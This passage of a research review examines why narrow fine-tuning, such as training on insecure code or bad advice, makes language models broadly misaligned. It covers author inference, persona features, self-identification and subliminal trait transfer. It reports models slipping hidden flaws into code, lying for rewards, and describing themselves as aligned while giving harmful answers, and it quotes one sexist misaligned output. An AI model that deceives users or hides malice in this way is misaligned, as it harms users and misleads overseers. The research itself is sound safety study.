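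Most of the model's answers were still normal. According to Nadaf, 20% were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour, though even those 48 questions make it easy to give a sinister answer.

The model hadn't simply lost its safety training. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans explains that it still refused most harmful requests. A comparison model the team trained to accept such requests gave ordinary answers to the questions about humans and AIs.

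*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeats the comparison on four models. GPT-4o scored their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is more aligned.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Insecure code lowered the score in every model, most of all in GPT-4.1. In the two Qwen models, secure code lowered it too, so the security flaws explain only part of their drop.

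### The same code for a security class

Secure and insecure programs do different things, so comparing them can't show what the model learned from the insecure ones. Betley and colleagues therefore built a third dataset that keeps the assistant's insecure code but has the user ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. GPT-4o trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers.

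If the model had learned values from the code's style or from statistical traces in it, both datasets should have had the same effect. The datasets differ in what the code implies about the assistant. Someone who slips a flaw into a beginner's program is careless or malicious, while someone who gives a teacher the example they asked for is being helpful.

The odds calculation for guessing an author gives the same result:

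odds of malice afterwards = odds before × P(flawed code | malicious, request) / P(flawed code | well-meaning, request)

Suppose a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in a beginner's program half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so once in a hundred times. Seeing one flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for a flawed program, both assistants would nearly always supply one, so the odds stay about the same however many examples follow.

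Another possible explanation is that a request for flawed code makes flawed code easier to predict, which leaves less for training to change. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf calculated how the first training step on each dataset would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each step moves every trainable parameter by the same amount, up or down, so the two steps are the same size. The step on unexplained insecure code still pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the step on requested insecure code on 69% of 75 prompts.

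The difference was small, about 7% of the push the two steps shared. A first step on harmless chat pointed even more towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code did. The purpose of the code therefore seems to matter from the start of training, but most of the initial push is unrelated to it.

By the end of training, Nadaf's model no longer showed the expected difference in its answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version. So the evidence that an innocent purpose prevents misalignment comes mainly from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

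An innocent purpose doesn't fully protect GPT-4.1 either. Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the classroom data and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they surrounded those questions with text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. When asked about gender roles this way, the model once answered that women belong in the kitchen. With the same added text, the rate was near zero for models trained on secure code and only 0.3% for GPT-4o trained on the classroom data.

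Author inference doesn't obviously predict this, because a teacher's request should excuse the assistant as much in the test as in training. GPT-4.1 may instead have learned that mentions of a legitimate purpose are followed by something harmful.

### Why the malice isn't confined to code

An assistant that is malicious only when writing programs would fit the insecure-code dataset just as well as one that is malicious everywhere. Evans suggests that the malice spreads because every example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the data counts against being malicious elsewhere. If that is right, adding harmless conversations to the training data should prevent malice in ordinary chat but not when code is involved.

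Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, and it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%.

They saw the same thing with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. A user who was bored on a road trip got normal suggestions, but 8.7% of the answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

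A model can therefore learn a character that appears only in certain settings. This is compatible with author inference, because people also behave differently in different settings, but it means we can't use the theory to predict how far a character will spread unless we know what else was in the training data.

### An assistant's code or another user's

After submitting their paper, Betley and colleagues tried the same training on a base model, which has no settled Assistant character. They presented each example as a conversation either between a user and an assistant or between two users. The table gives the probability of a misaligned answer after training.

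| Training code | Labelled as an assistant's reply | Labelled as a second user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 58.2% | 5.6% |
| Secure | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Subtracting the rate for secure code leaves an effect of about 56 points when the flawed code is labeled as the assistant's and 4 points when the same code is labeled as the user's.

Only the labels differ, so author inference can explain this gap but style can't. The labels determine whose character the code is evidence about. The model may also expect different things from the two speakers. People on programming forums often post flawed code out of ignorance, so an assistant that does it without comment is more suspicious. Wu and colleagues found a similar but much smaller difference when they presented the same everyday reactions either as the model's own replies or as another person's thoughts.

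The result comes from conference slides, which give no margin of error. The slides also don't specify whether each model answered the test questions under the labels used in its training. If both had to answer as "Assistant", the format was unfamiliar to the model trained on two users, and that alone may have made it show less of what it had learned.

The base model's high rate also shows that the effect doesn't depend on safety training. Evans reports that base models were more misaligned than chat models when the team tested both the same way.

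### Features that resemble characters

If training makes a bad character more likely, some trace of that character should appear inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a trace in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

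The researchers had trained misaligned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after this training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned. They subtracted the promising ones from the misaligned copies to see whether those copies' answers improved. Ten features had strong effects in both tests.

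The most powerful feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they added it to the original model, the model answered like a comic villain. A rise in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every normal one.

Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and deliberate understatement. Sarcasm is a style, but adding one of the sarcasm features to GPT-4o also made it give more false answers. So at least one feature changes both the style and the content of what the model writes.

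The sarcasm features also suggest that some misaligned models are imitating someone who is joking rather than someone malicious. Models trained on cartoonishly bad advice, such as never to see a doctor, gave more absurd answers and had more active sarcasm features. In models trained on subtly bad advice, the understatement feature tended to be active instead.

In another experiment, the team trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers. The model received a score but no text to copy, and it still became misaligned, so hidden traces from a teacher model are an unlikely explanation. A version without safety training referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

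The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. We would expect this if the original training had shifted the balance between characters the model could already play. But some misalignment can survive much longer retraining. After 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for a Python string.

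### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf first identified a persona subspace in a normal model, then tested whether bad training depends on it.

The internal state of Nadaf's model is a list of 5,120 numbers at each point in the text. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions of change in that list. On a map, for example, north and east are two directions, and together they span the whole flat surface but not height. Removing a subspace means deleting the part of the state that lies in it:

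h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the state, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. If the subspace is the surface of a map, a point 3 km east, 4 km north and 5 km up becomes (0, 0, 5), which keeps only its height.

Nadaf used the earlier comparison of reckless and cautious speakers to find four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces formed by each subject's directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent a reckless speaker in a similar way whether the subject is code or sport. Nadaf then removed the shared pattern at every step of a fine-tuning run on bad advice, and separately added it to the model without this training.

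| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training, persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same training, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No bad training, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect. Together, the two halves are fairly good evidence that something persona-like exists before the bad training and that broad misalignment depends on it, at least in this model.

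The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was training on. Removing the subspace may have kept it from learning to play any bad character at all. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, since it probably carried much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace did. When Nadaf instead removed the persona subspace after training, misalignment fell by only 36%.

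Nadaf also tested whether the range of subjects matters. If the model is inferring an author, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one. Training on four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by about 13 units more than combining four separately trained adapters did, which fits the prediction. When the answers were judged, the model trained on four subjects was misaligned 27% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for models trained on one, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

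### Villains on the web

A character that exists before fine-tuning must come from earlier training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the kind of text it comes from. They first located features that could cause misalignment in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. When they added it to a normal model, the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. Adding randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

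They then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. Documents about fictional villains, often from fan sites, kept appearing near the top, as did documents about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The top documents for the sarcasm features had no common topic but shared a mocking or ironic manner, so these features seem to come from a style that runs through many kinds of writing.

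The ranking shows which documents activate a feature, but not which ones the model learned it from. The models' training data is also secret, so Vetter and colleagues had to use a public collection instead.

If the villain persona comes from the villain stories, training a model on those stories should elicit it. Vetter and colleagues took the top documents for three features, had a model write a matching user request for each document, and cleaned up the formatting while preserving the text. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new request and answer.

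| Training data | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 4.6% | 32% |
| New answers inspired by the documents | 10.8% | 5% |
| New answers inspired by random documents | 6.7% | over 10% |

Training on the human-written documents never caused clear misalignment. Higher learning rates slightly increased the number of harmful answers but made many of the others nonsensical. The model-written answers caused more misalignment, even when the documents that inspired them came from a search based on a different model's feature. Answers inspired by random documents had a smaller effect overall, so the content matters, but it isn't enough by itself.

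The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing factor is the question-and-answer format or the way language models write. The assistant and user labels suggest that format matters, because an answer to a user is evidence about the assistant, unlike a page about a villain, which is evidence about the villain. Someone could settle this by having people write the answers.

OpenAI's tests with human-written data were also inconclusive. Models trained on that data became broadly misaligned only if they were also slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned before the training. So ordinary human text hasn't yet been clearly shown to cause emergent misalignment. Nearly all the evidence comes from training on text that language models wrote, or from reinforcement learning.

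### Other explanations

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* noted in November 2026. The main explanations lead to different predictions, though several could be true at once.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Author inference | The effect depends on what the text implies about the assistant, including its purpose |
| The broad change is easier to learn | Models stay narrow only if something in training discourages the broad change |
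| Similarity to the training data | Questions that resemble the training text get the worst answers |
| Persona collapse | All the model's characters become cruder, not just the Assistant |
| Conflict with the model's beliefs | Answers the model represents as wrong do more damage, even if they are harmless |

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) supports the second account. A model can learn to give bad advice on just one subject, but the researchers had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. General misalignment fitted the training data better than this narrow solution and was more robust to disturbance. That would explain why a model becomes misaligned in general instead of on one subject. It doesn't explain why asking for insecure code for a class prevents this, unless the request gives the model an even easier solution, such as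 following instructions. The account therefore seems to complement author inference more than it competes with it.

### Changing the format of the training text

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads more to questions that are similar to the training data. Before any bad training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal state. The closer a question was, the more harmful its answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the relationship is probably weaker for single questions.

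They also tested style more directly by changing the format of the training data. In one dataset, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes. In the chat version, the user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Across the datasets and models they tried, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the versions in ordinary language.

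So format can make a large difference even when most of the content stays the same. Similarity explains this easily, because the test questions are also in ordinary language. Author inference could explain it too, since a line inside a program is weaker evidence of what the assistant likes.

Converting the insecure code to ordinary language sometimes added claims that weren't in the code. For example, one program checks web addresses with a pattern that lets in lookalike sites. In the ordinary-language version, the assistant also falsely tells the user that the loose pattern is fine and that fixing it would be fussy. Some of the difference for insecure code may therefore come from these added claims.

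Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against an evil persona, because models prompted to be evil showed no correlation between distance and harm on average. But the correlations in individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Earlier experiments with biographical facts and economics answers also found that prompting a model and training it have different effects, so the comparison is weak evidence about what training does.

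Their comparison of internal directions is a better argument. In the model Olmo, the directions for misalignment from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the one from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of bad training data produces the same evil character.

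### Models that describe themselves as aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found that the choice of training data also affected how models described themselves. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on six kinds of bad data, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned one every time, yet they had also given harmful answers. When asked 350 questions ten times each, the insecure code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, and the legal and security models did so for more than 90%.

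When the researchers also showed the model trained on insecure code one of its own answers next to an alternative, it correctly identified its harmless answers as its own 97% of the time, but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time.

The mismatch between the model's behaviour and its self-description seems to count against the persona account, since a coherent character should describe itself in a way that fits its behaviour. The account could still explain the mismatch, because an assistant that hides flaws in a beginner's code is deceptive and would naturally claim to be harmless. The researchers favour a different explanation, that the model represents its behaviour and its self-description separately, so training can change one without the other. They found that the internal directions for the two were nearly perpendicular. Testing whether the model also lies about subjects unrelated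 to its own conduct would help decide between these explanations.

### Cruder characters

Persona collapse should also affect characters other than the Assistant. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, four models each played 100 characters and rated moral statements from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose from 19% to 73%, and repeated answers from the same character became less consistent in all four models. If training had only given the Assistant a worse character, the other characters should have answered much as before.

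Training on secure code caused much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%, a rise more than half as large as the one after insecure code. Across the four models, it reduced consistency by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the collapse may therefore be a side effect of training on any code. Collapse also doesn't explain why the Assistant's answers become malicious rather than just erratic, and the researchers suggest that the collapse happens alongside a change of character.

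### Answers the model represents as wrong

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. Training on the mildest mathematical errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst led to more than 60%. Since wrong sums are harmless, training data doesn't need harmful content to cause misalignment. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

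The researchers explain the effect as a conflict between what the model writes and what it represents as true. This would also account for the security-class result, because an assistant that supplies flawed code on request isn't passing it off as sound.

Author inference again makes nearly the same predictions. Anyone could make a small arithmetic error, but only someone who is joking or lying gives a nonsensical answer as if it were serious. The base-model result favours author inference, because the assistant label had far more effect even though the flaws in the code conflict equally with what the model has learned under either speaker's label. A cleaner test would train one version of a model on the worst mathematical answers labelled as the assistant's and another version on the same answers labelled as another user's, then give both versions the same test questions under both sets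 of labels.

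## Answers by one chatbot imitating another

In the base-model experiment with insecure code, a label identified the speaker. Usually a model has only the text to learn from, and the text's style and its writer suggest the same character. Researchers can separate the two by having one chatbot write in the style of another. When they trained models on such imitations, the models' writing became more like the imitated chatbot's, but they were no more likely to call themselves by its name.

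### Learning a name the text never mentions

In July 2026, Ziqian Zhong, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, collected several chatbots' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed any that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The model that writes the training text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. Zhong also trained control students on human-written answers to the same questions. Zhong then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, such as who it works for, eight times each.

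The table shows how often one student, the open base model OLMo-3-32B, claimed to be GPT or Claude.

| Training answers | Claimed to be GPT | Claimed to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

The human answers alone raised GPT claims by 20 points, partly because the student became more willing to name any model. Without that control, GPT-4o's answers would seem to have nearly twice their actual effect.

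Zhong's explanation is a form of author inference. The web now holds a lot of chatbot text, often labelled with the chatbot's name, so a base model can learn to link Claude's writing style to the name Claude. The results across nine base models fit this explanation well. The effect was stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, and GPT-4o's answers had no clear effect on Pythia, whose data predates ChatGPT. Students also tended to identify themselves as an older, more famous member of the teacher's model family. For example, a large Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We would expect this mistake if the student was guessing from what it had read, since it would favour the version people wrote about most, but not if it had somehow received its teacher's exact identity.

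Answers by GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on the name OLMo used for itself. Results varied among models that had already been through chat training, probably because some developers train a model's own name into it more firmly than others do.

### The same answers in caveman language

Zhong then tested whether style was responsible. For the three chat models that Claude's answers had affected most, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite those answers in the language of a cartoon caveman and remove the headings and bullet points. A list of territories by country now began "Me talk place names by country."

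Nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the original answers raised Claude claims by 66 points, and training on the caveman version still raised them by 28.

This is good evidence that the name came mostly from how the answers were written, but the rewrite replaced the grammar, the layout and most of the vocabulary at once, and dropped some details. The new style may also have counted as evidence against Claude, since no chatbot normally talks like that. A fairer test would be to have GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the answers in ordinary plain prose.

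### Separating the writer from the style

In Zhong's experiment, the answers were in the style of the chatbot that wrote them. A follow-up study had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer the same 1,000 questions while imitating each of the other two. The researchers prompted each imitation in two ways, by naming the chatbot to imitate and by showing three of its answers without saying whose they were. They then trained three student models on each of the twelve resulting datasets, for a total of 36 fine-tunes.

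To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, on 3,000 answers that the three teachers had written normally. It identified the right teacher for 82% of answers not used in training, compared with 33% expected from guessing. It also scores how strongly a text resembles each teacher's writing, so a successful imitation of Claude should raise the Claude score.

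| What the researchers measured | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' imitations, score for the imitated model | The teacher's normal answers | +13.7 points |
| Students' own writing, score for the imitated model | Training on the teacher's normal answers | +10.6 points |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | Training on the teacher's normal answers | +0.3 points |
| Students' claims to be the actual writer | Training on human answers | +17.7 points |

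The students picked up about three quarters of the teachers' shift in style, but they claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often (interval −1.6 to +2.2), so a large average effect is unlikely. Students whose writing moved further towards the imitated model didn't adopt its name more often. The researchers repeated the most successful imitation, Gemini writing as GPT from examples, with two more training seeds. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

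Each chatbot may leave a subtle fingerprint in its answers even when it imitates another, and students may take the name from that fingerprint. The researchers suggest this explanation but stress that they haven't found such a fingerprint.

A simpler explanation is that the imitations weren't good enough. In 35 of the 36 fine-tunes, the classifier still thought the student's writing resembled the actual writer's most. A reader looking for the likeliest author would reach the same conclusion, and the usual odds calculation shows how little a partial imitation would help. Suppose a normal Gemini answer is 3 times as likely to come from Gemini as from GPT, and an imitation brings this down to 1.5 times:

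odds on Gemini after 20 normal answers = 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1

odds on Gemini after 20 imitations = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1

Imitating GPT removes much of the evidence that Gemini wrote each answer, but the reader is still practically certain that it did. If student models infer authorship in a similar way, their style could shift gradually while the author they infer stays the same, until the imitations look more like GPT than Gemini. Training only on the imitations that fool the classifier could test this. Until someone runs that test, the result is weaker evidence against author inference than it first appears.

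DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini imitated Claude after being told its name, DeepSeek's claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points. The shift was 16 points when Gemini imitated Claude from examples, even though DeepSeek's writing moved further towards Claude's. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek responds more to how Claude handles a request, such as what it includes or leaves out, than to Claude's wording. That would also explain why DeepSeek kept part of Claude's name through the caveman rewrite. But this evidence comes from one student and mostly one teacher, picked out from many comparisons.

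The 17.7-point figure is also less reliable than the others. Training on human answers made DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B much less likely to give their own names, while training on chatbot answers had a smaller effect. Since OpenAI made GPT-OSS, some of its claims to be GPT may predate the training. Qwen claimed to be GPT 25 points less often after training on GPT-4o's normal answers than after training on human ones, which the researchers can't explain. Most fine-tunes used a single seed.

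### Does behaviour follow the name?

The name a model gives itself is poor evidence of its values or behavior, since the same model can call itself Claude in one language and DeepSeek in another. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once when asked short questions in eight languages, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake only in Chinese.

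In July 2026, another group of researchers tested whether models that call themselves Claude also behave like Claude. They were interested in Kimi K3, a Chinese model that introduced itself as Claude in 4 of 10 conversations. Three days later it did so in none of 40, so its developer had probably changed something. The researchers compared how seven models behaved with and without being told "You are Claude". In one test, the user openly offers a reward for a lie, for instance by promising to hire only candidates who say they have finished a task.

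| Model | Lied with no system prompt | Lied when told it was Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 63–69% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 87% | 97% |

Most of GLM's improvement came from having a normal assistant's prompt, whatever name was in it. A system prompt containing only the date cut its lying rate to 43%, and any assistant identity other than Claude cut it to between 20% and 40%. GLM seems to have become more like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never lied in these scenarios, but Llama and Gemma moved away from Claude's behaviour when given its name.

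The name had a larger effect on GLM's answers about topics politically sensitive in China. GLM answered 17% of these questions openly when responding as itself and 85% when responding as Claude. Describing its developer as a Western company had much of the same effect (62–81% open answers), so the name may work largely as a clue to which country's rules apply.

GLM's imitation of Claude was also somewhat exaggerated. In the lying test, it used the phrase "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM had apparently learned what people expect Claude to sound like.

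These experiments all used prompts, and several earlier experiments found that prompting and training change a model in different ways. Zhong made one check after training. A Qwen chat model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40% of the time, compared with 4% after training on human answers. Zhong asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and found that it had not adopted Claude's positions. For example, in all five of its answers about Taiwan, it said that the island is an inalienable part of China, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the question contested.

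That is fairly good evidence that a student model can adopt a teacher's name without its political positions, but Zhong tested positions that are hard to change. Qwen's developer has evidently trained them deeply into its models, since another Qwen model gave no open answers on such topics under any name. A value the developer never trained on, such as how readily the model recommends the cheaper product, would be a better test of transfer.

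### Subliminal learning

The fingerprint explanation depends on text being able to carry information about its writer that no reader would notice, and there is strong evidence that it can. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, which contained only numbers. The copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

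In GPT-4.1, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the version that appeared in *Nature*. Preferences also passed to students trained on the teacher's code or written reasoning instead of numbers. Misalignment could pass on too. A student became misaligned after training on the maths reasoning of a teacher that had been trained on insecure code, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless-looking examples.

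Cloud and colleagues found no readable clues in the data, and neither they nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably tell which trait a dataset carried. The transfer also mostly failed when the teacher and student were different models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, which suggests that the numbers contained a pattern specific to one model, with no general meaning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, however, did affect each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

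### Why a shared origin matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. The numbers it writes depend on the sum of *a* and *b*, its preference for owls depends on *a* alone, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, and therefore its sum to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's sum. Because the two weights affect the sum equally, training changes them equally, and both end up at 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

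In a student model with a different origin, the numbers might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*. That student could match the teacher's sum perfectly without changing *a*.

The theorem covers only a single small training step and doesn't predict how much of a given trait will pass on, but it applies surprisingly widely. In one demonstration, a small image network learned from a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's answers about which digit a picture showed.

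### How strong the effect is outside one model

Later experiments show that a shared origin is not necessary, though the theorem might seem to imply that it is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared small models that differ in known ways. A run counted as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
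|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of the animal's name. Transfer between unrelated models exists, but it is so weak that an ordinary experiment could easily miss it. That may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found none between OLMo and Qwen. The Qwen student named the cat 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after.

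The training method also affects whether a student picks up its teacher's trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that training all of a model's weights passes on the trait if there is enough data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had argued that the effect is a quirk of low-rank adapters, because it vanished under full training. In the later study, with 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, the student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full training. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student picked up the preference strongly. Researchers who study style often use adapters, so their experiments may be more exposed to hidden traces than a company's full training run on the same amount of text.

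Ordinary prose can also carry traits, but the results are mixed when the teacher and student are unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered general questions. Training on those answers made a student from the same model better at counting letters, but a student from a different family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026) did find transfer across families, and the trait was much closer to a value. The teachers differed in how readily they accepted a risk of harm to people to reach a business goal. Students from other families shifted in the same direction as their teacher after training only on correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which contained no requests for harmful help and no refusals. The two most affected students avoided harm 23 and 28 points more often when trained on the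 cautious teacher's answers. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and one student hardly showed it.

If a trace also works on an unrelated model, both models must associate it with the same trait, most likely because they learned from similar human text. Such a trace probably isn't an arbitrary pattern like the one in the owl numbers. Feng and colleagues report results consistent with the view that transfer between model families through prose depends on faint cues to meaning, which careful readers can often find. If so, some of what researchers call hidden traces is very subtle style, and a student model that responds to it may be inferring what kind of author wrote the text.

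### What this means for restyled text

A language model wrote the restyled text in most experiments on style, so hidden traces in that text could have caused some of the changes in values. The usual precaution, having the same model write a control dataset in another style, only partly rules this out. Cloud and colleagues' owl teacher and control teacher were the same model with different prompts, and both wrote only numbers, yet their students differed. So if GPT-4o writes warm replies for one dataset and cold replies for another, comparing the two cancels out whatever is constant in GPT-4o's writing, but not the hidden effects of the instruction to be warm.

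Tang and Yen had several models paraphrase the same teachers' answers. The difference between the cautious and the harm-accepting teacher remained whichever model did the paraphrasing, but the paraphrasing models also added effects of their own. The next table shows how training on paraphrases of an unmodified teacher's answers changed how often students avoided harm.

| Student | Paraphrased by Ministral-8B | Paraphrased by Granite-4.1-8B |
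|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −14.5 points | +18.6 points |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 points | +17.8 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | +13.1 points | +20.9 points |

For the Qwen student, switching from one rewriting model to the other made a difference of 33 points, larger than many of the effects researchers have attributed to style. Both models had the same instruction to paraphrase. The two sets of questions differed slightly, because Tang and Yen kept only those where the paraphrased answers were still correct, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

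This is compatible with the caveman result. A paraphrase keeps much of the original wording. After one model paraphrased the text, about two thirds of the telltale words that Tang and Yen tracked still distinguished the two teachers. Caveman language probably leaves far fewer of them.

The experiments with restyled text are not all equally exposed:

- **Swearing.** The control model trained on the original answers, which the rewriting AI hadn't touched, so hidden traces remain possible, as they do in the Trump-style experiment.
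- **Warm replies.** GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of the students was GPT-4o itself. But Llama, Mistral and Qwen students also made more errors, so traces that need a shared origin can't be the main cause. Fainter cues that work across families could still contribute.
- **Old bird names.** The names come from Audubon's book, so no model's traces can explain GPT-4.1's 19th-century persona.

A control using text that no language model has restyled would settle the matter. People could rewrite a few thousand answers by hand, or a short program could make simple changes, such as adding swear words from a list according to fixed rules. If students trained on this text show the same change in values, hidden traces weren't needed to produce it. A negative result would be harder to interpret if a program made the changes, because its swearing may not sound like any real person's. The test is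 well worth running because Vetter and colleagues got clear misalignment only from model-written text.

A cheaper version would use three or four rewriting models from families unrelated to the student, each writing in the same set of styles. If the students' values vary with the style regardless of which model wrote it, style is the likely cause. If they vary with the rewriting model, as they partly did for Tang and Yen, a result from only one rewriting model is weak evidence about style.

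## Tests that set a value against a surface feature

Most of the experiments described above change a text's style and try to keep its content fixed. Another approach is to pair a value with a surface feature in every example, then separate them and see which one a model follows. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Value Benchmark* that models usually follow the surface feature. The experiment involves no training and very little style, so this result does not prove that models learn style instead of values.

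### A lawyer choosing an AI agent

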